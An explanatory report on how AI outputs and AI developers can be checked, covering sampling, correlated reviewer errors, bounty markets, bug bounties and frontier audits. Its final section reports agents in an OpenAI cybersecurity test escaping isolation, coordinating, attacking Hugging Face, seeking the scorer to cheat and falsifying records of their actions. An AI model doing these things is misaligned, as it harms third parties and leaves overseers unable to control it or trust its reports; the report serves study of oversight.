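Expert review takes a lot of skilled time. At 40 hours each, checking the 722 manuscripts would take nearly 29,000 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work for one person. The right specialists are also hard to find. Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts connected to his own field and found only seven relevant to him, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Only one of the seven had a formal proof.

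Poor writing makes checking even slower. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, described a senior colleague's attempt to read a manuscript about one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. The theorem might still be correct. Polished presentation can also hide errors, as in the Deloitte report, whose false references looked professional enough to get past the firm's reviewers.

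Careful experts miss errors even in good conditions. The start-up Axiom Math says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages. All of the errors were minor and correctable. The count is the company's own, and it covers papers written by people. It can't be used to calculate what share of errors reviewers catch, because nobody knows how many they had already removed.

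Experts can check more work when software does part of the checking. If Lean has checked every step of a long proof, the expert can concentrate on the formal statement, the definitions behind it and any added axioms. A reviewer of an AI-written report could use software to confirm that each cited source exists, then read the sources to see whether they support the claims.

### AI reviewers and shared mistakes

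AI reviewers can read almost any kind of work in minutes, but their accuracy varies widely, as the software experiments in the previous section showed. They can also sound more certain than they should. When Lee asked ChatGPT about one of OpenAI's high-profile mathematical results, ChatGPT called it "a serious hallucination". A buyer who doesn't know whether the result is true can't tell whether ChatGPT was right.

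Using several AI reviewers may help less than buyers hope, because the reviewers can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) took multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer. If a question has four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The study found that models' errors are correlated, and substantially more so among accurate models and among models that share a developer or underlying architecture.

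Some of this agreement may occur because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others, as the study acknowledges. The study also used multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show how often two AI reviewers miss the same flaw in a long document. But the finding is a reason to be wary of simply choosing the two most accurate models as reviewers, because they may also be the most alike.

An example shows how much the overlap can matter. An AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 5% are defective. A checker catches 90% of the defective outputs and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones. A second, equally good checker then reviews everything the first one passed.

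| Arrangement | Defective outputs that pass | Sound outputs that pass | Defective share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| One checker | 50 | 9,025 | 0.55% |
| Second checker makes independent mistakes | 5 | 8,574 | 0.06% |
| Second checker catches half of what the first missed | 25 | 8,574 | 0.29% |
| Second checker makes identical mistakes | 50 | 9,025 | 0.55% |

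The second checker reduces the defective share almost tenfold if its mistakes are independent of the first's, and adds nothing if it makes the same mistakes. However, two independent checkers together reject 926 sound outputs, compared with 475 for one checker. Even with one checker, more than half of the rejected outputs are sound, so discarding every rejected output would waste a lot of good work.

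The chance that a passed output is defective also depends on how many outputs were defective before checking. If 30% were defective instead of 5%, the same single checker would pass 300 defective outputs and 6,650 sound ones. About 4.3% of the passed outputs would then be defective, nearly eight times as high a share, even though the checker's error rates had not changed.

A buyer can measure how often two checkers miss the same faults by giving both of them work with known faults. If there are 200 faults and each checker misses 20, only about two should get past both if the checkers are independent. If 12 get past both, the second checker catches only 8 of the 20 faults the first missed. A human reviewer or a set of tests may then be a better second check than another AI, even if it catches fewer faults on its own. Hiding the first checker's verdict from the second also helps, so that the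 second doesn't simply agree.

### Checking a sample

When there are too many outputs to check, a verifier can examine a random sample and estimate the error rate of the rest. If 300 random outputs contain no errors, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 1%. If the rate were exactly 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 outputs would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%, and at higher error rates the chance would be even lower.

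If a sample contains no errors, dividing three by the number of outputs checked gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate. A clean sample of 60 supports a rate below about 5%, while showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes a clean sample of about 3,000. The size of the whole batch hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample, so checking 300 outputs gives almost as much information about the error rate in a batch of a million as in one of 10,000. But a rate just under 1% would still leave nearly 10,000 errors in the million, and the sample doesn't show where they are.

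The calculation also assumes that the verifier recognises every error in the sample. A clean sample of 300 supports an error rate below about 1.1% if the verifier catches 90% of errors, and below about 2% if the verifier catches only half.

Mathematicians could use this method on OpenAI's unformalised results. If they drew 60 at random, read them carefully and found no serious errors, this would be good evidence that fewer than about 5% were seriously wrong. They couldn't use the formally checked results as the sample, because nobody picked those at random, and they may have been easier to prove or received more attention.

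A non-random sample can be badly misleading. Suppose an AI system answers customers' letters. Nine in ten letters are routine, and the system gets 0.2% of them wrong. The rest are unusual, and it gets 20% of those wrong, so its overall error rate is about 2.2%. A verifier who samples 300 routine letters has about a 55% chance of finding no errors, and could then wrongly conclude that the overall rate is below 1%. The verifier should draw at random from the complete list of outputs, or sample routine and unusual letters separately.

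A sample is also evidence only about the system that produced it. The error rate may change if the developer updates the model, or if the deployer changes its instructions or uses it for a new kind of work. The old result is then a poor guide to new outputs, and the verifier has to draw a new sample. A busy service could instead check a few random outputs every day, which would reveal a change sooner.

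The method also fails if the producer knows in advance which outputs the verifier will inspect, because the producer can take special care over those and neglect the others. To prevent this, the producer should hand over a complete, numbered list of finished outputs before anyone draws the sample. The verifier can then choose numbers from the list with a random draw that the producer can't predict or influence. If the producer can still edit the outputs after the draw, the verifier needs its own copies made before the draw.

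### What a report on one output should state

A bare "pass" leaves out most of what the reader of a verification report needs. Data Leverage, a blog about markets for data, proposed in April 2026 that AI companies and their checkers publish "attestation objects". These are verifiable records of who contributed what to an AI model or output, in what role and under what process of validation. One of its examples is a doctor who attests to having reviewed 100 answers from a health chatbot. A usable report on a single output should go further and state:

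- which version of the output the verifier checked. OpenAI records corrections to its manuscripts as new versions and keeps the old ones public, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so a check of the first version may not apply to the second.
- the exact claim that the verifier checked, and the important claims that it did not.
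- the method, including the version of any software. A Lean proof from before the July 2026 repair, for instance, is worth running again.
- who did the work, what qualified them to do it, and whether they have any connection to the producer.
- what the verifier took for granted, such as an unproved result in another paper or a figure that the client supplied.
- how many known errors the method catches and how much sound work it rejects, or that nobody has measured this.
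- how the verifier chose its sample, if it didn't check everything.
- what it found, including faults that the producer corrected before the report came out.
- the date, and the changes that would make a new check necessary.

For the manuscript on Lech's conjecture, such a report would state that the Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 but does not cover the main theorem, and it would name any specialist who had read the rest of the proof.

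## Paying open groups of checkers through bounties and deposits

A buyer can let anyone check the work and pay whoever finds an error, instead of choosing a verifier in advance. In the fullest version, the producer submits a deposit with the work. Outsiders then have a fixed period, often a week, to challenge the work by putting down deposits of their own. If nobody challenges it, the buyer accepts the work and the producer gets its deposit back. Otherwise, a judge or an automatic procedure settles the dispute, and the loser's deposit helps pay the winner and cover the cost of the hearing.

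Blockchain engineers call this design optimistic because everyone treats the work as correct unless somebody objects. The buyer needs a judge only when there is a dispute. It also doesn't have to trust any particular checker, since one competent challenger is enough, but the design fails if nobody checks the work.

### The verifier's dilemma

Luu and colleagues named this problem the verifier's dilemma in 2015. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, explain how it arises in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. At the time, computers called miners raced to add blocks of transactions to Ethereum's shared ledger. Miners were supposed to check one another's blocks for free, but checking slowed them down in the race. If they skipped it, they might build on an invalid block and lose their reward. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's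 Dilemma* (2020) found that the effect on Ethereum was small at the time but would grow as blocks got larger.

In a market with bounties, checking pays only if errors are common enough. Suppose a check costs the checker *c*, finding an error earns a bounty *B*, and the output has probability *p* of being wrong. The checker expects to gain *pB* − *c*, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *c*/*B*. If a check costs $10 and the bounty is $500, checking is profitable only when more than 2% of outputs are wrong. Below that rate, a checker who wants to make money stops looking, and nearly 20 errors in every 1,000 outputs can get through.

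The threshold is higher if checkers miss errors or compete with each other. A checker who catches 90% of errors needs an error rate above 2.2%. If five equally fast checkers examine every output and only the first to report an error gets the bounty, each needs an error rate above 10%.

Producers also react to checkers. Suppose a producer saves $50 by doing careless work that turns out wrong, and loses a $1,000 deposit if anyone catches it. Carelessness is profitable whenever the chance of a check is below 5%. If checkers examined everything, producers would take care, checkers would find nothing and leave, and carelessness would become profitable again. The market can balance only where about 2% of outputs are wrong and checkers examine about 5% of them, so roughly 19 errors in 20 get through. A larger deposit doesn't lower this error rate, because fewer checks are then enough to deter carelessness,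 and checkers examine fewer outputs. Cheaper checks or a larger bounty would lower the error rate.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves more generally that if checkers report only "success" or "fail", no payment rule can create a stable situation in which the producer and checkers all always act honestly. A very large bounty makes the remaining error rate small, but it also gives a producer a reason to submit a wrong answer and have a friend claim the money. The producer's deposit has to be larger than the bounty to prevent this.

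### Planted errors and what they cost

People who are paid for each check can approve the work without reading it. *Flow* (2019), the design of another blockchain, points out that adding more checkers doesn't solve this, since each has the same reason to be lazy. Teutsch and Reitwießner propose paying checkers only for the errors they find, and planting enough errors to make the search worthwhile.

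Suppose 0.5% of outputs are wrong, a check costs $10 and the bounty is $500. The organiser plants errors in another 1.5% to reach the 2% error rate at which checking breaks even. In 1,000 outputs there are then 5 real errors and 15 planted ones, and the bounties come to $10,000, the same as the cost of 1,000 checks. The producers' deposits cover the $2,500 for real errors, and the buyers pay the remaining $7,500, or $7.50 per output. Planted errors therefore don't make checking cheaper, but they stop people from collecting money for checks they haven't done.

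The organiser could plant fewer errors and offer larger bounties. If it plants one error in 1,000 outputs and there are no other errors, the bounty has to be at least $10,000. The average cost is the same, but a checker who examines 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of earning nothing and may want extra pay for that risk.

Planted errors also have to look like real ones, or checkers will learn to search only for the planted kind. This is easy when the output is a number, but in a written report somebody has to invent plausible falsehoods, keep the list of them secret and remove them before the buyer relies on the text. The share of planted errors that checkers find also gives the organiser a measure of their catch rate.

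### How Truebit settles a dispute

Teutsch and Reitwießner designed Truebit to let Ethereum users outsource computations that were too large for the network itself. It works as follows:

1. A customer posts a task, a reward and a tax that funds the bounties.
2. A lottery picks one solver from those who have lodged a deposit.
3. The solver runs the task and publishes the hashes of two answers, one right and one wrong. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. It commits the solver to both answers without revealing them.
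4. A random draw tells the solver, and nobody else, which answer to submit. About once in 1,000 tasks it is the wrong one.
5. Verifiers check the submitted answer and secretly commit to a challenge if they think it is wrong.
6. If nobody challenges, the solver proves that the draw did not call for an error, reveals the answer and collects the reward. A verifier who challenged a planted error wins a jackpot, and the solver hands over the right answer. Any other challenge starts a dispute game.

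In the dispute game, both sides run the task and record the state of the machine after every step. The solver publishes hashes of this state at, say, ten evenly spaced points, and the challenger names the first one that differs from its own record. The error must lie between that point and the one before it, so the players repeat the procedure within that tenth of the computation. For a task with a million steps, six rounds isolate a single step. Ethereum's miners then run only that step and decide who is right. A player who misses a deadline loses.

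A challenger who loses forfeits its deposit, and half of it goes to the solver. A solver who loses pays the challenger, refunds the customer's tax and forfeits the rest of its deposit to the jackpot fund.

The incentives are expensive even though the judges do very little work. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate the tax at 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the task, so a $10 computation would carry a tax of $50 to $500. The tax is this high partly because one verifier per task is too few when verifiers choose tasks at random. With an average of five honest verifiers per task, the chance that none of them checks a given task is below 1%.

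An attacker could also try to drive the verifiers away. Truebit halves each winner's share of the jackpot for every additional challenger, so that nobody gains by claiming it under two names. This rule would let an attacker wait for a planted error, challenge it a hundred times and reduce the jackpot to almost nothing. Honest verifiers would stop expecting to be paid and leave, and the attacker could then submit a false answer. The proposed defence is for verifiers to keep choosing tasks at random and to decide whether to stay by counting their competitors' deposits. This defence works only if the attacker can't afford to flood the system with deposits.

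*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes replacing the jackpots with a system in which several chosen solvers each submit an answer and play a dispute game if they disagree. This gives everyone a steadier income, but the customer pays for the same computation several times.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) names Arbitrum and Optimism, two networks that handle simple computations for Ethereum, as examples of dispute games used in practice. These games can be slow. *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (2025) describes one with 21 moves per player and reports a general consensus that each player should have a week in total for its moves.

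### Proving which model produced an output

A language model is a program, so a dispute game can also settle whether a provider ran it correctly. The game can establish that a named model produced a given output from a given prompt, which matters to customers because a provider could charge for an expensive model and secretly run a cheap one. But it doesn't establish that the output is correct. If Deloitte had supplied a proof of this kind with its report, the proof would have confirmed that the model wrote the false references, without showing that they were false.

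Engineers have two main ways to prove the first claim. The optimistic way applies the dispute game to a neural network and narrows the disagreement to one layer or one operation. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) puts the cost of opML, the best-known version, close to the cost of running the model. However, the result typically becomes final only after seven days, and a dispute can expose the user's prompt.

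Different chips also round numbers slightly differently, so two checkers who honestly run the same model may not get exactly the same result. *TAO* (2025) deals with this by setting a tolerance for each operation. If the theoretical limits on rounding error are too loose to settle a dispute, a committee votes.

*Fortytwo* (2025), a paper on a rival design, reports that an opML service run by the company ORA has processed millions of model runs without a successful attack. This is limited evidence of security, since a market where nobody checks would also record no successful attacks. The paper also describes the seven-day wait as unacceptable for most practical uses.

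The other way is to use a zero-knowledge proof. The provider publishes a hash of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), then runs the prompt and produces a mathematical proof that the output follows from those weights and that prompt. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights, rerunning the model or waiting for challengers.

The drawback is the computing needed to create the proof, which *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* treats as the method's bottleneck. Teutsch and Reitwießner wrote in 2017 that, with many proof systems of the time, a customer had to outsource the same small matrix multiplication thousands of times before checking the proofs took less time than doing the calculation itself. Researchers have since worked on methods that need less computing, for example in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026),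 but even a proof that took no computing to create would cover only the first claim.

Some blockchain projects have an AI judge score the quality of each output, a method called Proof of Quality. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* warns that producers can learn to write nonsense that the judge scores highly.

### Questions that no machine can settle

Dispute games cannot decide whether a report's advice is sensible. Peer prediction can pay checkers for such judgements without knowing the right answer, based on how well each checker's judgement matches that of another who examined the same work. Paying for agreement alone would fail, because two lazy checkers who approve everything always agree.

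A simple version pays each checker $40 for agreeing with a colleague about the same report, and charges each $40 if their judgements of two different reports agree. Suppose 20% of reports are defective. Two checkers who make no mistakes always agree about the same report, and agree about two different reports 68% of the time by chance. Each earns an average of $12.80, enough to cover the cost of a $10 check. Checkers who approve everything earn nothing, because they also always agree about different reports, so the charge cancels the payment.

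*It Takes Two* (2024) proposes peer prediction as an answer to the verifier's dilemma on blockchains. But rare errors are still a problem in the simple version above. If only 2% of reports are defective, careful checkers' verdicts on different reports match 96% of the time, so they earn only $1.57. The $40 would have to rise to about $255 to cover their costs.

Collusion is a bigger weakness. Two checkers could arrange to reject every report with an odd number of pages. Their verdicts would always match on the same report and match half the time on different ones, so each would earn $20 without reading anything. Checkers who ask similar AI models for a verdict would also earn money when the models make the same error, which happens often, as the previous section described.

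In a prediction market, traders could instead buy a contract that pays $1 if an expert panel later finds a serious error in a report. A price of 5 cents would suggest about a 5% chance of that. A checker who spent $10 and found an error would gain 95 cents per contract, so they would need 11 contracts to recover the $10. To save money, the panel could examine only one report in ten, chosen at random, and cancel the trades on the rest. The checker would then need 106 contracts to recover the $10 on average. Somebody has to sell those contracts, and sellers who haven't read the report lose money to buyers who have, so the organiser would probably need to subsidise the market.

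The producer could also trade in the market on its own report to make it look sound, or bribe the panel. If the panel tends to make a particular mistake, traders profit by predicting it. In *Market-Based Adversarial Verification for AI Outputs*, Manuel-Devadoss and Prasad propose a related market in which checkers bid for the right to assess a claim and stake money on their verdict. Someone or something still has to decide whether the verdict is correct, since that determines whether the checker gains or loses money.

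### What bug bounties show

Software companies already pay open groups of checkers on a large scale through bug bounties, which are standing offers of money to anyone who reports a security flaw. The reporter usually pays no deposit, and the company that makes the software judges the report.

The data-transfer program curl had a bug bounty from April 2019 until the end of January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, its founder, Daniel Stenberg, counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. The share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities fell from over 15% in earlier years to under 5% in 2025. Stenberg blamed AI-written reports, along with worse reports from people.

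Most of the burden fell on the judges. Three or four members of curl's security team reviewed each report, often for half an hour each and sometimes for much longer. At half an hour each, the team spent about 12 person-hours per real vulnerability when 15% of reports were valid, and 35 when 5% were. If their time was worth $100 an hour, 35 hours comes to $3,500, nearly three times curl's average award of $1,220.

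The inequality behind the verifier's dilemma explains why this happened. If an AI agent can write a report for 10 cents and the average award is $1,220, submitting it is profitable if its chance of being valid is better than 1 in 12,000. Because reports are now so cheap to produce and false alarms carry no penalty, people submit too many of them, whereas the earlier problem was that people checked too little because checking was expensive.

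A deposit would change this. If a reporter forfeits $50 for an invalid report and wins $500 for a valid one, submitting pays only when the chance of success is above about 9%. Stenberg rejected a fee because international payments and refunds would create work and some people with genuine findings would stay away. He had already tried softer penalties, but LWN, a Linux news site, reports that people soon stopped admitting to AI use on the submission form and that those he banned could open new accounts. The developers of Firedancer, software for the Solana cryptocurrency network, introduced a charge in October 2026. Ng reports in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* that anyone who wants a bounty must destroy one unit of the currency per report, even if the report duplicates an earlier one.

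Removing the money seemed to work at first. Stenberg wrote on his blog that reports to curl fell substantially in February, though he had also moved reporting to a different website that month. A new wave began in about March, even though there was still no bounty. In *The pressure* (2026), posted in May, he said the project was getting more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025, and that the reports were much better than before. The project had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, a record. In one week in April, though, only one report in seven proved valid, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. Better reports didn't reduce the workload, because a detailed and plausible report takes longer to judge than obvious nonsense.

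Other programs have had similar trouble. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source software, saying the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. Google's main bounty program now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, according to the company's *Expanding Transparency*. Duplicates waste the checkers' time as well as the judge's, since usually only the first to report a flaw gets paid. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, paused new submissions in spring 2026. HackerOne, the bounty platform that had hosted curl's program, said AI had upset the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.

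Yet the market as a whole is growing. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, said that payments to researchers rose 26% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. She expects rewards to fall for routine flaws but hold steady for flaws that depend on how a business works. She also argues that adding more AI models doesn't provide the variety of a human crowd, because developers train them on similar data. Her company sells access to that crowd, so she has an interest in this conclusion, but the evidence on correlated errors supports it.

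Judges are turning to AI too. Ng reports that HackenProof, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency projects, received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026 and says AI sorts 70% of its submissions without human help. This relieves the bottleneck only if the AI rarely rejects a valid report. If it tends to miss the same flaws as the software's developers or their AI reviewers, it may reject the most valuable reports.

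### Where an open market could work now

Security flaws suit an open market because the person who reports one can often prove it to the judge by making the program fail. An open market could plausibly also work for other errors that are hard to find but easy to confirm, such as invented references, wrong sums and figures copied incorrectly from a public source. For machine-checked proofs, the proof assistant already checks the steps, but a bounty could reward anyone who shows that the formal theorem differs from the one in the paper.

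Bounties are affordable for checking references. Suppose a report has 200 references, 1% are false, and a challenger using software can check each for $1. A full check would cost $200 and should find two false references, so a bounty of slightly over $100 for each one would make the check worthwhile for one challenger. The judge needs only a few minutes per challenge, and a refundable $20 deposit would discourage guesses. At A$150 for each of the roughly 20 errors Rudge found, Deloitte would have paid about A$3,000, or about 3% of the A$97,587 it had to refund.

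Open checking requires that strangers be allowed to read the report, which rules out most confidential work, and that the buyer be able to wait. Advice, forecasts and research quality are poor candidates for now, because the judge would have to repeat much of the expert's work to settle a dispute. Bug bounties operate at scale for software, whether people or AI wrote it, and dispute games do for blockchain transactions. Open markets for checking AI-written reports and advice are still mostly proposals.

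## Auditing an AI system and the company that built it

A customer deciding whether to rely on an AI system for the next year needs to know how it will behave on work it hasn't done yet, and whether its developer tests and protects it properly. The customer can't wait to find this out by checking outputs one at a time. Most of the evidence is inside the company, where bounty hunters can't reach it, so an auditor has to examine it there.

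Miles Brundage and colleagues set out a detailed plan for auditing "frontier" AI developers and their systems. A developer counts as frontier if its general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best. Brundage and four of his co-authors work at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside auditing of AI companies. Other co-authors work for organisations that test AI systems, such as Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and these organisations could gain from more demand for audits.

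### Why the audit covers the whole company

The plan covers four areas of risk:

- misuse, as when a criminal uses the system for a cyberattack
- unintended behaviour, as when an AI agent permanently deletes important files
- information security, including theft of customers' data or of the model's weights
- "emergent social phenomena", such as users who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

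Brundage and colleagues compared this list with 300 recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI. The list covered every incident except those that didn't involve a frontier system or didn't cause very significant harm. One of the exceptions was a machine-learning book with invented citations, so an audit of this kind might not cover the errors in the Deloitte report.

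An auditor can be right about one system and still mislead people about the company. The flagship chatbot may be well controlled while staff use a more capable internal model with fewer safeguards. A company can relax a filter or connect a new tool without changing the model. A model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may still help someone who splits the request across several. A developer may guard its public product well but keep the model's weights on a poorly protected server, where a thief could copy them and run the model without any safeguards.

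Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company's computing hardware and management as well as its models. Records of how the company used its chips can point to a model it hasn't disclosed. If the logs account for 92% of the available computing time, hidden work can have used at most 8%. At a large company, that could still be enough to train a substantial model. The 8% limit also holds only if the auditor knows about every chip.

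### From claim to retest

A developer might claim that criminals can't use its chatbot to write working attack software, and that its safety team approves every release. The auditor first restates each claim in a form that evidence could disprove. The claim about criminals might become "skilled testers who try for 200 hours will not get working attack software".

The auditor also needs criteria from outside the company, such as laws and industry standards, because a developer that promises very little can easily keep its promises. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that claims only "we thought about safety before deploying this system". No detailed set of criteria for frontier systems is generally accepted yet. The auditor should write down the tests and pass marks before seeing any results, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards.

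The two sides then agree on the audit's scope, which is the set of models, risks and departments it covers. A narrow scope costs less but lets the company submit only its best-behaved product. The auditor should be free to widen the scope if it finds something unexpected, and should state in its report what it left out and why.

Next, the auditor and the company agree on a contract that sets out what the auditor may see, how it must protect the information and who settles disputes. If the company refuses a request without good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it.

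In the testing stage, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and adds its own. To check the claim about attack software, testers act like attackers and change their approach whenever it fails. Random prompts are a poor substitute, because a criminal searches for a prompt that works and then reuses it. The auditor also tests a version of the model without safeguards to learn what it could do if the safeguards failed.

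The auditor has to use records and interviews to check the claim about the safety team, because testing can't settle it. Suppose the company made 40 releases last year and skipped the approval for four of them. An auditor who checks ten releases at random has a 30% chance of missing all four. Checking all 40 removes that risk, but the company may still have left a release off the list. Interviews may also reveal things that aren't in the records, such as a manager pressing the safety team to sign early.

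The auditor then drafts a report with its conclusions, the reasons for them, its level of confidence and its recommendations. The company can correct factual errors and supply missing evidence, and the auditor records these responses so that readers can see what changed. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board and some regulators, and giving the public a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

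If the audit found faults, the company may repair them before publication. The auditor should then repeat the failed tests and add new ones of the same kind. A company that blocks the exact prompts the testers used will pass the old tests even if slightly different prompts still cause the same faults.

### What each kind of access can establish

Black-box access only lets auditors send inputs to a system and see its outputs. White-box access lets them examine everything, including the weights and training data, and grey-box access falls in between.

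| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the current product responds to the tester's prompts | What the model can do without safeguards, and what other models the company has |
| Special interface with several versions and removable safeguards | How much the safeguards reduce harmful answers | Abilities that ordinary prompting doesn't bring out |
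| Model internals | Whether further training uncovers hidden abilities, and whether the model shows signs of holding back | Whether staff follow the company's rules |
| Documents and logs | What the rules are, and what staff recorded | Anything that nobody wrote down or that the company withheld |
| Staff interviews | How people make decisions in practice | Facts that staff don't know or won't discuss |

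Auditors need access to both the model and the company's staff, because neither can replace the other. An auditor can't learn from the full weights whether the safety team has the power to stop a release, and even candid staff can't report a fault they haven't noticed. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had no more access than an ordinary user.

### The developer's case for secrecy

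Developers have good reasons to restrict access. Anyone who handles the weights could leak them, and thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier companies. A detailed account of a safeguard can help an attacker defeat it. Privacy law limits who can read customers' conversations, and export controls may prevent foreign auditors from seeing some material. An auditor that works for several developers could also pass ideas from one to another.

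Other industries have ways to manage these risks. When two companies plan a merger, they may put sensitive files in a "clean room", where a few people can study them without passing them on to those who set prices or design products. An AI company can similarly have auditors work in its offices on monitored computers, or split the material so that no auditor sees all of it.

Auditors may eventually be able to test a model without seeing its weights and without showing their test questions to the company, which could train its next model on them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have tried software called PySyft, which keeps both the weights and the questions secret by running the tests inside a protected area of a chip. So far they have used it only on small models that no customer relies on.

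These arguments justify controls on how an auditor handles the weights or the details of a weapons test. They are much weaker reasons to hide who did an audit, what it covered or which requests the company refused. Brundage and colleagues found that companies sometimes don't name their outside evaluators. Withholding the names protects no technical secret and makes the work hard to judge.

### Four levels of assurance

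The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) tell readers how much an auditor took on trust. The costs below are the paper's own loose estimates.

| Level | Typical length and cost | Access | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Special interface to one system, some internal documents and a few interviews | Most of what the company says |
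| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, safety records and staff from several departments | That the sample is typical and the company isn't deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | All models, relevant staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | That nobody has tampered with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat |

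At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could confirm that the company followed its own approval process for a particular release. AAL-3 should catch most deliberate concealment. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor has to assume that the company will cheat if it can, such as checking compliance with a future safety agreement between the United States and China.

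The best current practice reaches AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues count a review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, among the first examples. METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. The researchers recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 soon for the leaders. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, given investment in protecting secrets and standardising methods, and guessed that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in early and late 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

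The main obstacle to the higher levels is proving that nothing is missing. An employee can carry out a model's weights on a USB stick, and no test of the public product will reveal it. One remedy is to pay rewards to staff who report hidden work. Researchers are also developing "proof of training", a technical record that would show what a company's chips were used for.

Auditors at these levels also need to notice changes as they happen without exposing more secrets. They could place a colleague inside the company, or install a device that sends out a few agreed measurements and can't receive commands. Neither method has had a full trial at AAL-3.

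The levels describe confidence, but Brundage and colleagues don't give an error rate for any of them. Nobody knows how many serious faults an AAL-1 audit misses, or whether an AAL-2 audit would miss half as many. They propose measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This would be a start, but two auditors can agree and both be wrong.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

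In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents were apparently looking for information about the automatic scorer so they could cheat on the tasks.

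Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the work in OpenAI's offices. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they did. OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its planned repairs. The investigation therefore had no pass mark and gave no opinion on the company, which made it narrower than an audit. In places, though, the investigators had deeper access than AAL-1 requires.

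METR's team had planned to stay two days. It first received about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, then about 200 more. When the team traced a random sample of messages back to their authors, it found that most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the exercise and estimated that METR had seen roughly 30% of it. OpenAI invited the team back, and by the third visit the team had about 1,300 transcripts, which covered a little over 90% of the activity on the message board.

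The team checked the larger collection by drawing 100 messages at random and found the likely author of 99 of them among the transcripts. By the sampling arithmetic used earlier, one miss in 100 is consistent with a true gap of up to nearly 5%. The extra data changed the findings as well as the confidence in them. METR learned only on the third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of the record of their own actions.

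Three people had six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They couldn't read them all, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model search for suspicious behaviour and then read selected passages themselves. The model made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of one early chart, which the team didn't notice for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis.

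The team couldn't question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down. The team also couldn't search the company's systems directly. It had to trust that the transcripts OpenAI supplied were complete, though it saw no sign of deletions.

METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to run the model. That is about $22,000 per investigator per day on the premises, and the total falls within the estimated cost of an entire AAL-1 audit. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) objected that the same company supplied the tool, funded the work and was its subject. It also quoted Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, who called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. Using another developer's model would have reduced the conflict of interest, but OpenAI would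 then have had to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor.

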